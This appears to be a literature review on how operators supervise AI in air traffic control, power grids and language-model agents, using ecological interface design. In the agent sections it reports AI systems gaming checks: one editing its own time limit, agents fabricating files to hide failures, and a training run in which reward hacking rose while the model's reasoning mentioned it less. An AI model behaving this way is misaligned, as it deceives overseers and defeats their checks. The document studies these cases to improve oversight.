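The diagram in MAHALO mainly showed the traffic, with one line of text about the adviser's aim. In a Delft master's thesis, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) tried to show more about the agent while keeping the ecological display.

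The agent was a rule-based route planner that divided the airspace into a grid and calculated which cells an aircraft could reach at set times. It discarded cells that would bring the aircraft too close to an obstacle or make it too late, then chose the shortest remaining route or the one with the most separation. Berning added these steps to the abstraction hierarchy, which normally leaves out whoever does the work, and kept the agent's view separate from the physical one.

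The starting display showed the proposed route and the areas where a detour would be safe. Three further layers showed the agent's grid and turning limits, the cells it had ruled out and why, and the cells it classed as feasible, shaded by its rating of each. A controller could therefore see when the agent's own settings had led it to rule out a point that was safe in the real airspace. A display like this might reveal that someone had set a program's minimum separation to 3 miles instead of 5.

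Ten students and staff answered questions about still images of traffic, such as why the agent hadn't considered a particular point. As they saw more layers, they gave more correct answers and became more confident. Starting from the feasible routes worked better for questions about the agent's strategy, while starting from the grid worked better for questions about which settings would have to change for the agent to choose differently.

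The rise in confidence is reassuring only because correct answers also rose. But participants saw the layers one after another and answered the same questions each time, so some of the improvement may have come from more time to think. They also had up to seven and a half minutes per scene, whereas a controller might have to answer an advisory within 30 seconds.

A more serious limitation is that Berning didn't measure participants' awareness of the traffic as a whole. Participants concentrated on understanding the agent and, in Berning's judgement, didn't consider the overall situation. Similarly, operators in the nuclear simulator who had extra displays about a program noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Berning recommends testing understanding of the agent and awareness of the overall situation together, in moving traffic.

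### Controllers find fault with newer agents

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked British controllers to think aloud while watching two agents control simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises plans for many aircraft at once. The display highlighted the aircraft that limited what the agent could do with a selected flight, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

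This was enough for the controllers to criticise the agents in detail. Hawk treated one aircraft as a constraint because a faster one might catch up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They also couldn't see why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans were useful but took more effort to interpret.

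Trust depended on whether the agents controlled traffic to a professional standard, and repeated lapses made the controllers increasingly negative. The controllers did not always trust an agent that was safe and easy to understand. This agrees with MAHALO and adds a little to it, because the controllers could often say what was wrong with an agent's reasoning. But the findings are preliminary, there was no comparison with a display that lacked the highlighting, and the faults concerned the quality of the controlling more than its safety.

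*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the changes it made to its plan. Instructors and controllers can study the replay after a session, but its designers think so much detail would burden controllers during routine operations.

Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, build a planner from the same constraints that an ecological display shows. Their program searches the safe options for a route with few turns. It averaged about 3 milliseconds per route in one test, fast enough for a controller to try out alternatives while working. They chose a search method over machine learning because its steps can be traced, and because they think learned planners are still a long way from use in real air traffic control. They haven't yet tested whether controllers understand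 the planner's choices any better or can tell when one is wrong.

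## How are power grid, railway and air traffic projects using the two frameworks for AI?

These projects mostly use the two frameworks to decide what an AI system should show and which tasks it should take on. One planning tool for the Dutch power grid has reached a working control room, but most of the other work is designs and prototypes. There is still little evidence on whether any of this work helps operators catch bad advice from an AI system.

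### Adviser, partner or controller

The European project AI4REALNET develops AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million. Grid operators need help relieving overloaded lines, and railway dispatchers need help rescheduling trains after a disruption. Air traffic supervisors have to decide when to split or merge the sectors that controllers manage.

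The project has built reinforcement-learning agents for the grid and the railways, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025. Some of these agents divide a large network into smaller problems. Others are hierarchical, with one part setting a goal such as "reduce the load in Region A by 20%" and other parts choosing the actions. For airspace sectors, the project uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate layouts and keeps the best ones while a person steers it.

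Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* how the project uses both frameworks. They want AI to support situation awareness by pointing operators to critical parts of the network. To design the displays, they use ecological interface design to determine what to show and how. They combine it with the Joint Control Framework, a method for describing which person or machine does what and when, to help determine when to show it.

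What the operator needs also depends on how much the AI does. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides and acts | What the operator must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | The AI gathers information and may propose options. The operator acts. | What matters in the network, and where the good options are |
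| Joint decision-making | Both can observe, decide and act independently. | Who is doing what, when and how |
| AI in full control | The AI carries out simple functions by itself, and the operator directs them. | What each function does, and enough about the network to take over after a fault |

The last arrangement is the hardest to supervise. Leyli-abadi and colleagues hope that operators won't normally need to intervene in these "black-box" functions, but require that operators can take detailed control when something fails. Doing so requires an up-to-date picture of the network, which people tend to lose when they only monitor it.

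In every arrangement, the operator also needs to know how long each option will remain available. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. Suppose a line will overheat and disconnect at 14:20. If changing a power station's output takes 15 minutes, the operator has to decide on it by 14:05. A switching action that takes two minutes can wait until 14:18. A display that shows only the 14:20 deadline would not show that the first option expires 15 minutes earlier.

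Railway signals work independently of the rescheduling system, so a bad rescheduling decision can delay trains but shouldn't make them collide. This makes full automation easier to justify for railways than for power grids, where one overload can lead to others and eventually to a blackout.

The project's prototype interface, InteractiveAI, has four panels that show the network, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. In one example, an alert shows that a line is loaded to 112% of its limit, and the recommendations include switching a substation and reducing a generator's output by 3 MW. The advice appears beside the problem, but an operator would still have to work out why the switching helps.

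*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a further component meant to predict when an agent is about to fail. An early warning would give the operator time to catch up on the situation before taking over. But the predictor may also fail in unfamiliar situations, and the lack of a warning could then make operators more complacent.

In February 2026, Bessa reported that the partners had tested the components within the project and planned to integrate them at RTE, the French grid operator, in April. The project has also defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for assessing operators' workload and trust. CORDIS reports no results from operators for the year to September 2025.

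### Linking a switch to its purpose

To understand why switching a substation helps, an operator needs to see how the equipment serves the grid's goals. *Work Domain Analysis of Electric Transmission Networks and Operation* (Hilliard, Brath and Jamieson, 2024) models this using the physical, functional and purposeful distinctions that experts make at a North American transmission operator. The model connects equipment to goals through means-ends links, as in the abstraction hierarchy for the heated tank, and also describes causes and effects.

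A much simplified hierarchy for relieving an overloaded line might look like this (the entries are illustrative and don't come from their model):

| Level | In the power grid |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply electricity reliably and at reasonable cost |
| Laws and priorities | Conserve energy, keep the grid stable, survive the loss of any one component |
| Processes | Generate, route and balance power |
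| Equipment | Generators, lines, transformers and switches, with their limits |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is, and which switches need someone on site |

One of these switches is a busbar coupler, which joins two busbars, the conductors that lines connect to inside a substation. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, so power takes different routes through the grid. This can relieve an overloaded line without paying a power station to change its output. But it makes the network more complicated to operate and could overload a line elsewhere. An operator who can follow the links upwards from the coupler can see both the benefit and the drawbacks.

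N-1 security is the requirement that a grid survive the loss of one component. Suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations, and each can carry 100 MW. If each carries 60 MW, both are at 60% of their limit. If one fails, the other has to carry all 120 MW, which is 120% of its limit. Separate gauges for the two lines would show nothing wrong before the failure, so the display needs to show what would happen after one.

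The grid suits ecological interface design better than air traffic does in one respect, because it has a conservation law, as the heated tank does. Apart from small losses, the power that flows into a substation must flow out. AI4REALNET trains one of its neural networks to maintain this balance when it estimates power flows. This rules out impossible estimates, but an estimate can balance and still assign too much power to one line and too little to another.

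Hilliard and colleagues made their model to guide the development of real-time support for operators. Designers could base a display on this analysis, but it doesn't by itself show that operators would supervise an AI better.

### A choice of plans instead of one recommendation

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, took a more practical approach with GridOptions, a tool that suggests how to relieve congestion by switching substations. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in part of the 110 kV grid. Operators use it the evening before the day in question, when they can wait an hour for an answer.

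The tool is usually described as AI, but it relies on optimisation and not on a model that has learned from data. It works in five steps:

1. It calculates how heavily each line would be loaded under every permitted substation arrangement, for each period of the next day, with and without the loss of a component. To save time, it uses a simplified model of power flow.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within safe limits for longest.
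3. It combines them into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that depends on line loading, the amount of switching and the number of open couplers. The tool tries many random weightings of these factors, so some plans favour low loading and others favour little switching.
4. It groups similar plans and picks about 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. It checks these with the more detailed simulator that operators already use.

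The operator then sees a table that compares the plans and can open the detailed calculations for any hour. With made-up numbers, three plans might compare like this:

| Plan | Highest loading after one failure | Hours with a possible overload | Substations switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all couplers closed | 118% | 6 | 0 |
| Plan B | 104% | 1 | 2 |
| Plan C | 93% | 0 | 5 |

Plan C is the safest by this measure but needs the most switching. An operator might still choose plan B if the one remaining overload falls in an hour when a power station can easily reduce its output.

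Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe this as evaluative AI, in which a program gives evidence for and against several options. They expect it to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the program, because operators have to apply their own expertise. That seems plausible, since someone comparing three plans is less likely to anchor on one of them. In GridOptions, the evidence is mostly a set of scores, and the operator has to decide how much each score matters.

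A choice of plans doesn't protect against a mistake that affects all of them. The detailed simulator in step 5 can catch errors in the simplified model, but both use the same forecast of supply and demand. If the forecast misses a surge in solar power, every plan may look safer than it is. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts are usually flawed and want to check the plans afterwards against real measurements. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. That would encourage operators to work out a solution themselves, but the comparison would still depend on the forecast.

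When TenneT first deployed the tool, operators got a fixed shortlist of plans instead of a new set every day. Generating new plans took too long, and operators had to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they could use it. The tool still calculated how each plan on the shortlist would perform the next day. TenneT updated the list less often, for example once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Operators could therefore study new plans when they had time, and use the screen to judge whether a familiar plan suited the day. However, an unusual day may need a plan that isn't on the list.

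Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. These figures show that the tool finds useful plans, but not whether operators make better choices with it or would notice an unsafe plan.

Similar tools elsewhere are mostly at an earlier stage. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that they are still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support, and that their user interfaces are underdeveloped.

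### What if the best plan isn't on the list?

An operator comparing the plans on the screen can't see the ones the program failed to find. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these missing plans can matter, using TenneT's data for one very congested day. On that day, the loss of a component could have pushed a line to 144% of its limit if all couplers stayed closed.

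They looked for every plan that offered a best available trade-off between four measures: the highest line loading, the number of open couplers, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent away from the standard arrangement. Each hour has roughly 20,000 to 39,000 possible arrangements, so there are about 10¹⁰⁶ possible plans for a day, far too many to check.

Their method works because operators want few changes. A plan with five changes divides the 24 hours of the day into six blocks, and there are only 33,649 ways to do this. For each block, the program can look up the arrangement with the lowest peak loading. The search took less than three minutes, not counting the substantial work of calculating the line loadings beforehand.

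The program found 83 distinct trade-offs, including a plan that kept the highest loading to about 80% with five changes. An evolutionary search, given 30 minutes, found only 9 of the 83 in its best configuration, and no plan that kept every line below 100%. An operator who saw only the search's results could reasonably have concluded that switching wouldn't solve the problem, and paid power stations to change their output instead.

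Groeneveld and colleagues didn't compare their method with GridOptions, so their result doesn't show that GridOptions misses important plans. But GridOptions uses random weightings, which can't guarantee a complete list. A tool that offers several options should therefore show the operator whether it has searched all possible options or only a sample.

A complete list creates a different problem, because about 164 million plans share those 83 trade-offs, an average of nearly two million plans for each set of four scores. Plans with the same scores may still differ in ways that matter to the operator, such as whether they use a substation where a crew is working. The calculation also uses a simplified power-flow model and a fixed forecast, so a plan that looks safe could still cause voltage problems. The study involved no operators, so it doesn't show how people would choose from such a list.

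### Sharing a decision about the grid

GridOptions gives the operator information, but the operator can give little back. Koster's (2025) Delft master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, explored how a similar tool could move from advising operators to making decisions with them. Koster observed operators in TenneT's control room, simulated realistic congestion with GridOptions, and used the Joint Control Framework to map possible patterns of cooperation.

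The framework sorts what people and machines perceive, decide and do into six levels. Mussi and colleagues describe the levels, and the examples here show how they might apply to a congestion plan:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 6: situation | Solar output is rising faster than forecast. |
| 5: goals | Keep the grid safe if any one component fails. |
| 4: trade-offs | Accept more switching in return for lower loading. |
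| 3: plan | Open a coupler at 09:00 and close it at 16:00. |
| 2: constraints on carrying it out | Someone has to be on site to operate one of the switches. |
| 1: equipment and actions | The coupler is open. |

The framework also places each step on a timeline and records who takes it. For example, the program might notice the rising solar output (level 6) and propose a plan (level 3). The operator knows that nobody can reach the switch before 10:00 (level 2), so the program looks for another plan and finds one with more switching. The operator then decides whether that is acceptable (level 4). If the screen showed only the plan, the operator could do little more than accept or reject it.

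These levels resemble the abstraction hierarchy, but the hierarchy describes the grid regardless of who runs it, while the Joint Control Framework describes how people and machines share the work of running it. A designer can use the hierarchy to decide that the screen should show line limits, and the framework to decide that they should appear when the operator is comparing plans.

Koster used the cooperation patterns to design an interface with a dashboard for relieving congestion and a display of how uncertainty develops over time. Showing uncertainty seems particularly useful because operators often have to react at short notice when actual conditions differ from forecasts.

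The evaluation relied on expert feedback, which can reveal whether an interface design makes sense to people who know the work, but not how often operators would reject a bad plan.

### An assistant that takes over routine tasks

In air traffic control, the CODA project has gone further in specifying how the controller and an AI assistant divide tasks. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, which a French-led team developed with a researcher from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The assistant can take over routine tasks such as preparing a handover to the next sector, but the controller is always responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

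Whether a task counts as routine depends on the situation. The assistant may handle a speed change that smooths traffic flow, but not one that keeps two aircraft separated. It also leaves alone any aircraft involved in a suspected conflict.

The assistant has three modes:

- In Manual, it monitors the traffic and informs the controller.
- In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
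- In Proactive-Strong, it takes over the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto this.

To choose a mode, the assistant rates the traffic, the number of tasks and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). It estimates mental state from physiological and behavioural signals, and a high rating means that the controller needs more support. For each factor, it combines the current rating with a prediction for the near future:

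score = w₁ × current rating + w₂ × predicted rating

The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, medium traffic that will soon be heavy scores 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode, but that score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time so that the assistant doesn't keep switching modes.

The assistant can enter Proactive-Strong only if it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This rule is meant to be cautious, but a sensor failure during a traffic peak could make the assistant return to asking for approval, which adds work when the controller has the least time for it.

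The screen has one column for the controller's tasks and one for the assistant's. Each flight appears as a card that moves between the columns when responsibility changes, next to a timeline of upcoming work. A short message explains what has changed and why, what will happen next, and what the controller can do about it. This directly supports teamwork awareness. For example, a controller can see that a task will pass to the assistant if nobody responds.

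The team developed the display in three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight expert controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience. They set several limits:

- Five seconds is "much too short" for a veto. Ten would be better, and 15 better still.
- The controller should be able to take a task back until the assistant has started it.
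- The display should show mode changes five or six minutes ahead. Three minutes "becomes uncomfortable".
- A simple fatigue warning is enough, with details available on request.
- The assistant's information should appear on the radar screen, with a symbol next to any value it has changed.

They also didn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work, and they recommended using it in moderation so that controllers keep their skills. The precise times are only a starting point because they come from the last workshop, which had just two expert controllers.

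Even 15 seconds may not be enough in Proactive-Strong. The assistant enters this mode when it estimates that the controller needs the most support, so the controller may be too busy to read the notification, and silence counts as consent. Proactive-Light avoids this problem because the assistant does nothing without approval, and the Army aviators in Vogl and colleagues' experiment understood the situation better when they decided on handoffs themselves. But approving every task takes time, which could cancel out much of the help.

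The assistant also can't detect all of the controller's intentions. A controller may deliberately delay an instruction to keep several options open for sequencing the aircraft, but the assistant detects only an overdue routine task. Veyrié and colleagues expect the controller to veto or take back the task in such cases, which again requires the controller to notice the message in time.

CODA is a research prototype, and the workshops didn't measure how it affects awareness, workload or performance. Veyrié and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bonelli and colleagues for the first tests with people using the system.

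## Can the two frameworks help people supervise language-model agents?

The two frameworks can probably help when the work has firm rules, such as moving money or records, but less when it is open-ended, such as researching a question. A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to turn a goal into a plan, then carries out the plan by running code, editing files or using websites. Its supervisor is often the person who wants the result, so they have to approve the agent's actions and judge its output while doing their own work.

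### More output than anyone can read

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two city names. Reading the messages would take about half an hour.

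An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it carries out the plan. Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap. For example, Sakana AI built a system to automate research and limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A full log would include that edit, but a supervisor would have to find it among all the other entries.

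The volume grows quickly when a whole company uses agents. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal to double engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

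| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

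The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that the AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so the share could also have stayed flat because people overlooked more problems.

AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the workload problem. In a developer survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), people who used AI review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as people who didn't, though those who struggled most may also have been the most likely to adopt it. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests and said that AI authorship had changed how they expected contributors to communicate. The company StrongDM has given up on human review and tells its agents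 that people must not review the code.

### How supervisors cope

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, users also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, as in the out-of-the-loop problem.

The evidence for approval fatigue seems stronger than the evidence for lasting harm to people's thinking. For lasting harm, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. That study didn't test whether anyone became worse at supervising an agent.

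However, supervisors already take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe Dhanorkar and colleagues' study of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed the available checks.

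Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies:

- The supervisor writes down their own view before seeing the agent's.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, instead of asking about each one.
- The agent stops for explicit verification before consequential actions.
- The organisation plants known errors in the agent's output and checks whether supervisors catch them.

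Planted errors look especially useful because they directly measure whether supervision works. They may also keep people alert. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 tasks and the organisation plants one in every 100, the reviewer encounters an error about every 91 tasks. But as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, planting errors is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge employees.

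These remedies make people look more carefully, but don't determine what they should look at. Passi and Singh want displays to provide "actionable" transparency, meaning the few cues that let someone recognise a failure while they can still act on it. They found that many displays instead show whatever is easy for the system to produce, such as a scrolling log. Goal-directed task analysis could help designers choose the right cues.

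### A proposal to map the agent's intentions

*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) proposes using ecological interface design for such displays and identifies two gaps that make agents hard to supervise.

The open-loop gap is a lack of continuous feedback about what an agent is doing and why. An agent may make hundreds of decisions before it presents a result, and its interpretation of the goal can drift in the meantime. The metacognitive gap is the difference between how well people think they understand and control the agent and how well they actually do. Fluent output widens this gap because it can sound competent even when the model's reasoning is poor.

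To close the open-loop gap, Simões-Marques would replace the usual progress bar with a live map of the agent's work at four levels. Suppose an agent manages a patient's long-term care and wants to reduce how often the patient has blood tests. The entries in the last column are illustrative:

| Level | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why: the person's overall intention | Keep the patient's kidney disease under control |
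| Abstract function | Logic: the agent's plans and causal models | Results are stable, so test less often |
| Generalised function | Tools: the software and actions it uses | Change the schedule in the hospital's booking system |
| Physical form | Execution: data flows and code | The request sent to the booking system |

The agent would also present its sub-goals for approval at "semantic checkpoints" before acting on them. A doctor who saw the sub-goal "test less often because results are stable" could object that the latest result was worse. Without the map or the checkpoint, the doctor might learn about the change only after the patient became seriously ill.

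To close the metacognitive gap, the display would show how certain the agent is about different branches of the task, including options it considered and rejected. The agent would also ask for clarification when it is unsure what the person wants. Simões-Marques hopes this would keep people from drifting into passive monitoring.

The paper reports no experiment, so it is still unknown whether such a display would help people catch errors. Each part has a plausible benefit, but the checkpoints and the uncertainty display also have obvious problems.

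Checkpoints take time. If someone supervises 12 agents and each presents 25 sub-goals a day, the 300 approvals take five hours at a minute each. The supervisor will probably start approving without reading, which is the fatigue Mitchell and colleagues describe. It would be better to save checkpoints for actions that are hard to reverse. A checkpoint also covers only what the agent intends to do, so a supervisor can approve a good sub-goal that the agent then carries out badly.

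The uncertainty display depends on the agent detecting when it might be wrong. Simões-Marques cites research in which language models presented flawed medical reasoning with great confidence. An agent that has misread a blood test may therefore appear certain and not ask for clarification. Tatasciore and colleagues found with their confidence labels that moderate uncertainty is also hard to use.

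### Is this still ecological interface design?

Simões-Marques cites Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper and keeps the names of four of its five levels, but the map describes the agent's operations rather than the work.

The difference is clearest at the abstract function level. For the heated tank, this level contains conservation of mass and energy, which hold even if the operator or the control program is wrong. In Simões-Marques's version, it contains the agent's plans and causal models. If the agent wrongly classifies the patient's results as stable, the map will show them as stable.

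Such a map could still help a supervisor see that an agent has misunderstood its goal or is about to use the wrong tool. It covers much of the same information as the SAT model. Berning also showed an agent's workings on an ecological display, but kept the agent's view separate from the physical one.

Without a separate view of the work, the supervisor has no independent standard for judging the agent. Any step the agent misunderstands or leaves out of its account will be wrong or missing on the map too. The supervisor may not notice, because a neat hierarchy from purpose to code looks complete.

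A supervisor who relies on maps of the agents also has more to follow with each agent added. With 12 agents, there would be 12 maps, plus the messages between the agents. If all 12 are working on the same database, one display of the database and its rules could cover them all. The supervisor would still need the agents' records, but only to find out which agent had broken a rule.

### Moving a customer database

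This hypothetical example shows how the original method might work for a language-model agent. An online shop asks an agent to move 1,000,000 customer accounts to a new database over a weekend. The accounts hold $12.40 million in store credit. About 4,000 customers have two accounts each, and the shop wants the agent to merge each pair.

| Level | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | On Monday, all customers can log in, see their orders and spend their credit |
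| Abstract function | Every old account has exactly one new home; total credit stays the same; every order belongs to an existing customer; anyone who opted out of marketing stays opted out |
| Generalised function | Export, merge duplicates, convert, load, check, switch over |
| Physical function | Old database, new database, conversion script, loading tool, backup |
| Physical form | The individual tables and files, and the servers that hold them |

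The second row contains the invariants, which have to hold no matter how the agent does the work. The agent does not appear in the table, so the table would be the same if a person moved the data by hand.

Suppose that when the agent merges two accounts, it keeps the credit from the newer one and drops the credit from the older one. Its log contains these entries:

- Exported 1,000,000 accounts.
- Merged 4,000 pairs of duplicates.
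- Loaded 996,000 accounts with no errors.
- Checked store credit: $12.31 million in the file, $12.31 million in the new database.

Every entry is true. The agent checked its work, but it compared the new database with the file it had produced after merging the accounts, when the credit was already missing. Simões-Marques's map would probably not show the problem either. At a checkpoint, the supervisor would see the sub-goal "merge duplicate accounts" and rightly approve it.

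An ecological display would compare the new database with the old one. For the number of accounts, the balance is:

old accounts − merged accounts − new accounts = 1,000,000 − 4,000 − 996,000 = 0

So no accounts are missing. For store credit, it is:

unexplained loss = old credit − new credit − credit deliberately cancelled

The shop hasn't cancelled any credit, so the loss is $12.40 million − $12.31 million, or $90,000. This calculation resembles the mass balance that exposed the leak in the tank.

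The display can also help the supervisor find the cause. If it shows total credit after each process in the third row, the supervisor sees $12.40 million after the export and $12.31 million after the merge. They can then look at a few merged accounts and find the mistake without reading the agent's code or its reasoning.

A program could calculate the loss and block the switch-over automatically, and the shop should have it do so. The display is more useful for deciding what to do next. Perhaps some of the missing credit had expired and the shop would be willing to cancel it. The agent can't settle that by itself, but someone who sees an unexplained $90,000 can ask the finance department.

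This approach works only if the display gets its totals directly from the old database, since a figure supplied by the agent could contain the agent's mistake. Radar helped controllers notice false aircraft positions because it, too, was a separate source. The agent also must not be able to edit the check, since Sakana's system tried to edit its own time limit. Finally, the shop has to freeze the old database or take a snapshot, because customers who spend credit during the move would change the total.

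The invariants don't catch every error. If the agent swapped two customers' balances, the total would still be right. The shop could catch this with a stricter rule requiring each new account to hold the combined credit of the old accounts it replaces. But suppose the agent merged the accounts of a married couple because they shared an email address. The number of accounts, the total credit and the credit in each new account would all pass the checks, yet two people would share one account. To catch this, the shop needs a good definition of a duplicate, and probably someone to look at a sample of the merged accounts.

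Researchers could test such a display with SAGAT, since the operator can usually pause a database migration. They could ask the operator how much credit the new database holds (level 1), whether any of the loss is unexplained (level 2), and what customers will experience if the switch-over goes ahead (level 3). They should also plant faults like the ones above and count how many the operators catch when they use a log, a map of the agent, or a display of the invariants.

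### What an agent's written reasoning leaves out

The agent in the database example kept an honest log and still hid the error. A display that relies on an agent's reasons has a further problem, because the agent may leave out relevant actions.

A display of an agent's reasons could draw on the reasoning that many language models write out as they work, but Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't obtain.

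In October 2026, Google published an example of reward hacking involving its Gemini 4 Argon model. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on both a model's written reasoning and its solutions.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

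A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to products. But the run shows that training can make a model's reasoning look better without improving what the model does, and a supervisor can't tell from the text whether this has happened.

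An agent's written reasoning is still worth reading. Suppose an agent takes an improper shortcut in 50 of 1,000 tasks. If its reasoning leaves out 11.2% of those shortcuts, a supervisor who reads everything will miss about 6. At 36.4%, the supervisor will miss about 18 but still find about 32. An admission is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent took no shortcut.

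A display should present an agent's reasons as claims to check, and take its evidence from the work itself. In the care example, the display could put the patient's blood results next to the agent's statement that they are stable. In the migration, it could show the credit balance next to the agent's report that the check passed. If the two disagreed, that would be a good reason to stop the agent.

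Displays of stated reasoning could also make the reasoning less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may train agents on users' approvals, so an agent could learn to produce confident summaries that tired supervisors accept. If supervisors base their approvals on the agent's written reasoning, training on those approvals would also reward reasoning that wins approval. This risk is speculative, but it resembles what happened in Google's training run. Developers could reduce it by not training on approvals from people who had seen the reasoning.

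### What if the work has no fixed rules?

The database is a favourable case, because records and money are easy to count. The physical laws that govern a power plant also stay the same for decades, whereas an agent might compare suppliers in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon. One could object that such work has no stable constraints to display, and that nobody will do an expert analysis for an hour-long task.

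This seems partly right, but much digital work does have firm rules, because people built it around them. Accounts have to balance, every invoice needs an order, and no file should depend on a deleted one. People chose these rules, so a broken one is weaker evidence of a fault than water missing from a tank, but an unexplained $90,000 is still worth investigating.

Other constraints limit what an agent may do and stay the same across many tasks. An organisation can decide once that its agents must not spend more than $500 without approval, email customers, or change files outside their project. One display of spending, messages and changed files could then cover both the conference and the suppliers. It would show when an agent exceeds its limits, but not when it does the job badly within them.

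Specialists' knowledge of their subject can also serve as a source of constraints. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could analyse videos of fruit flies. One task was to classify when each leg was on the ground and when moving. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the work with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had already gone wrong.

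The plot works like a small ecological display, although nobody in the laboratory seems to have called it that. It shows a fact about flies that doesn't depend on how the agent works, so Ryo didn't have to prescribe a method. The agent could separate the two phases with a speed threshold or a trained classifier, and the same check would apply either way.

The laboratory's researchers faced a dilemma when instructing an agent. If they gave it detailed instructions, they did much of its work, but if they gave it very few, it had to make more assumptions. Constraints offer a compromise because they specify what must be true of the result and leave the method open.

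Such checks can also fail in the laboratory. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs would still alternate and the plot would look normal, but each label would refer to the wrong frame.

In another task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, its answer was close enough to pass, so a check on the final number couldn't reveal the error. A display of how many flies had contributed to the result would have revealed it immediately, but someone would have had to think of including that count.

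Vicente and Rasmussen conceded this weakness for industrial plants, where designers can't display constraints they don't know about. The problem is worse for agents doing varied work, since each new kind of task needs its own list. A language model could draft the list cheaply, which would answer much of the objection about cost. But if the agent doing the work also writes the checks, it may make the same mistake in both, as it did with the store credit. A different model, or preferably someone who knows the work, should at least review the list before the agent starts.

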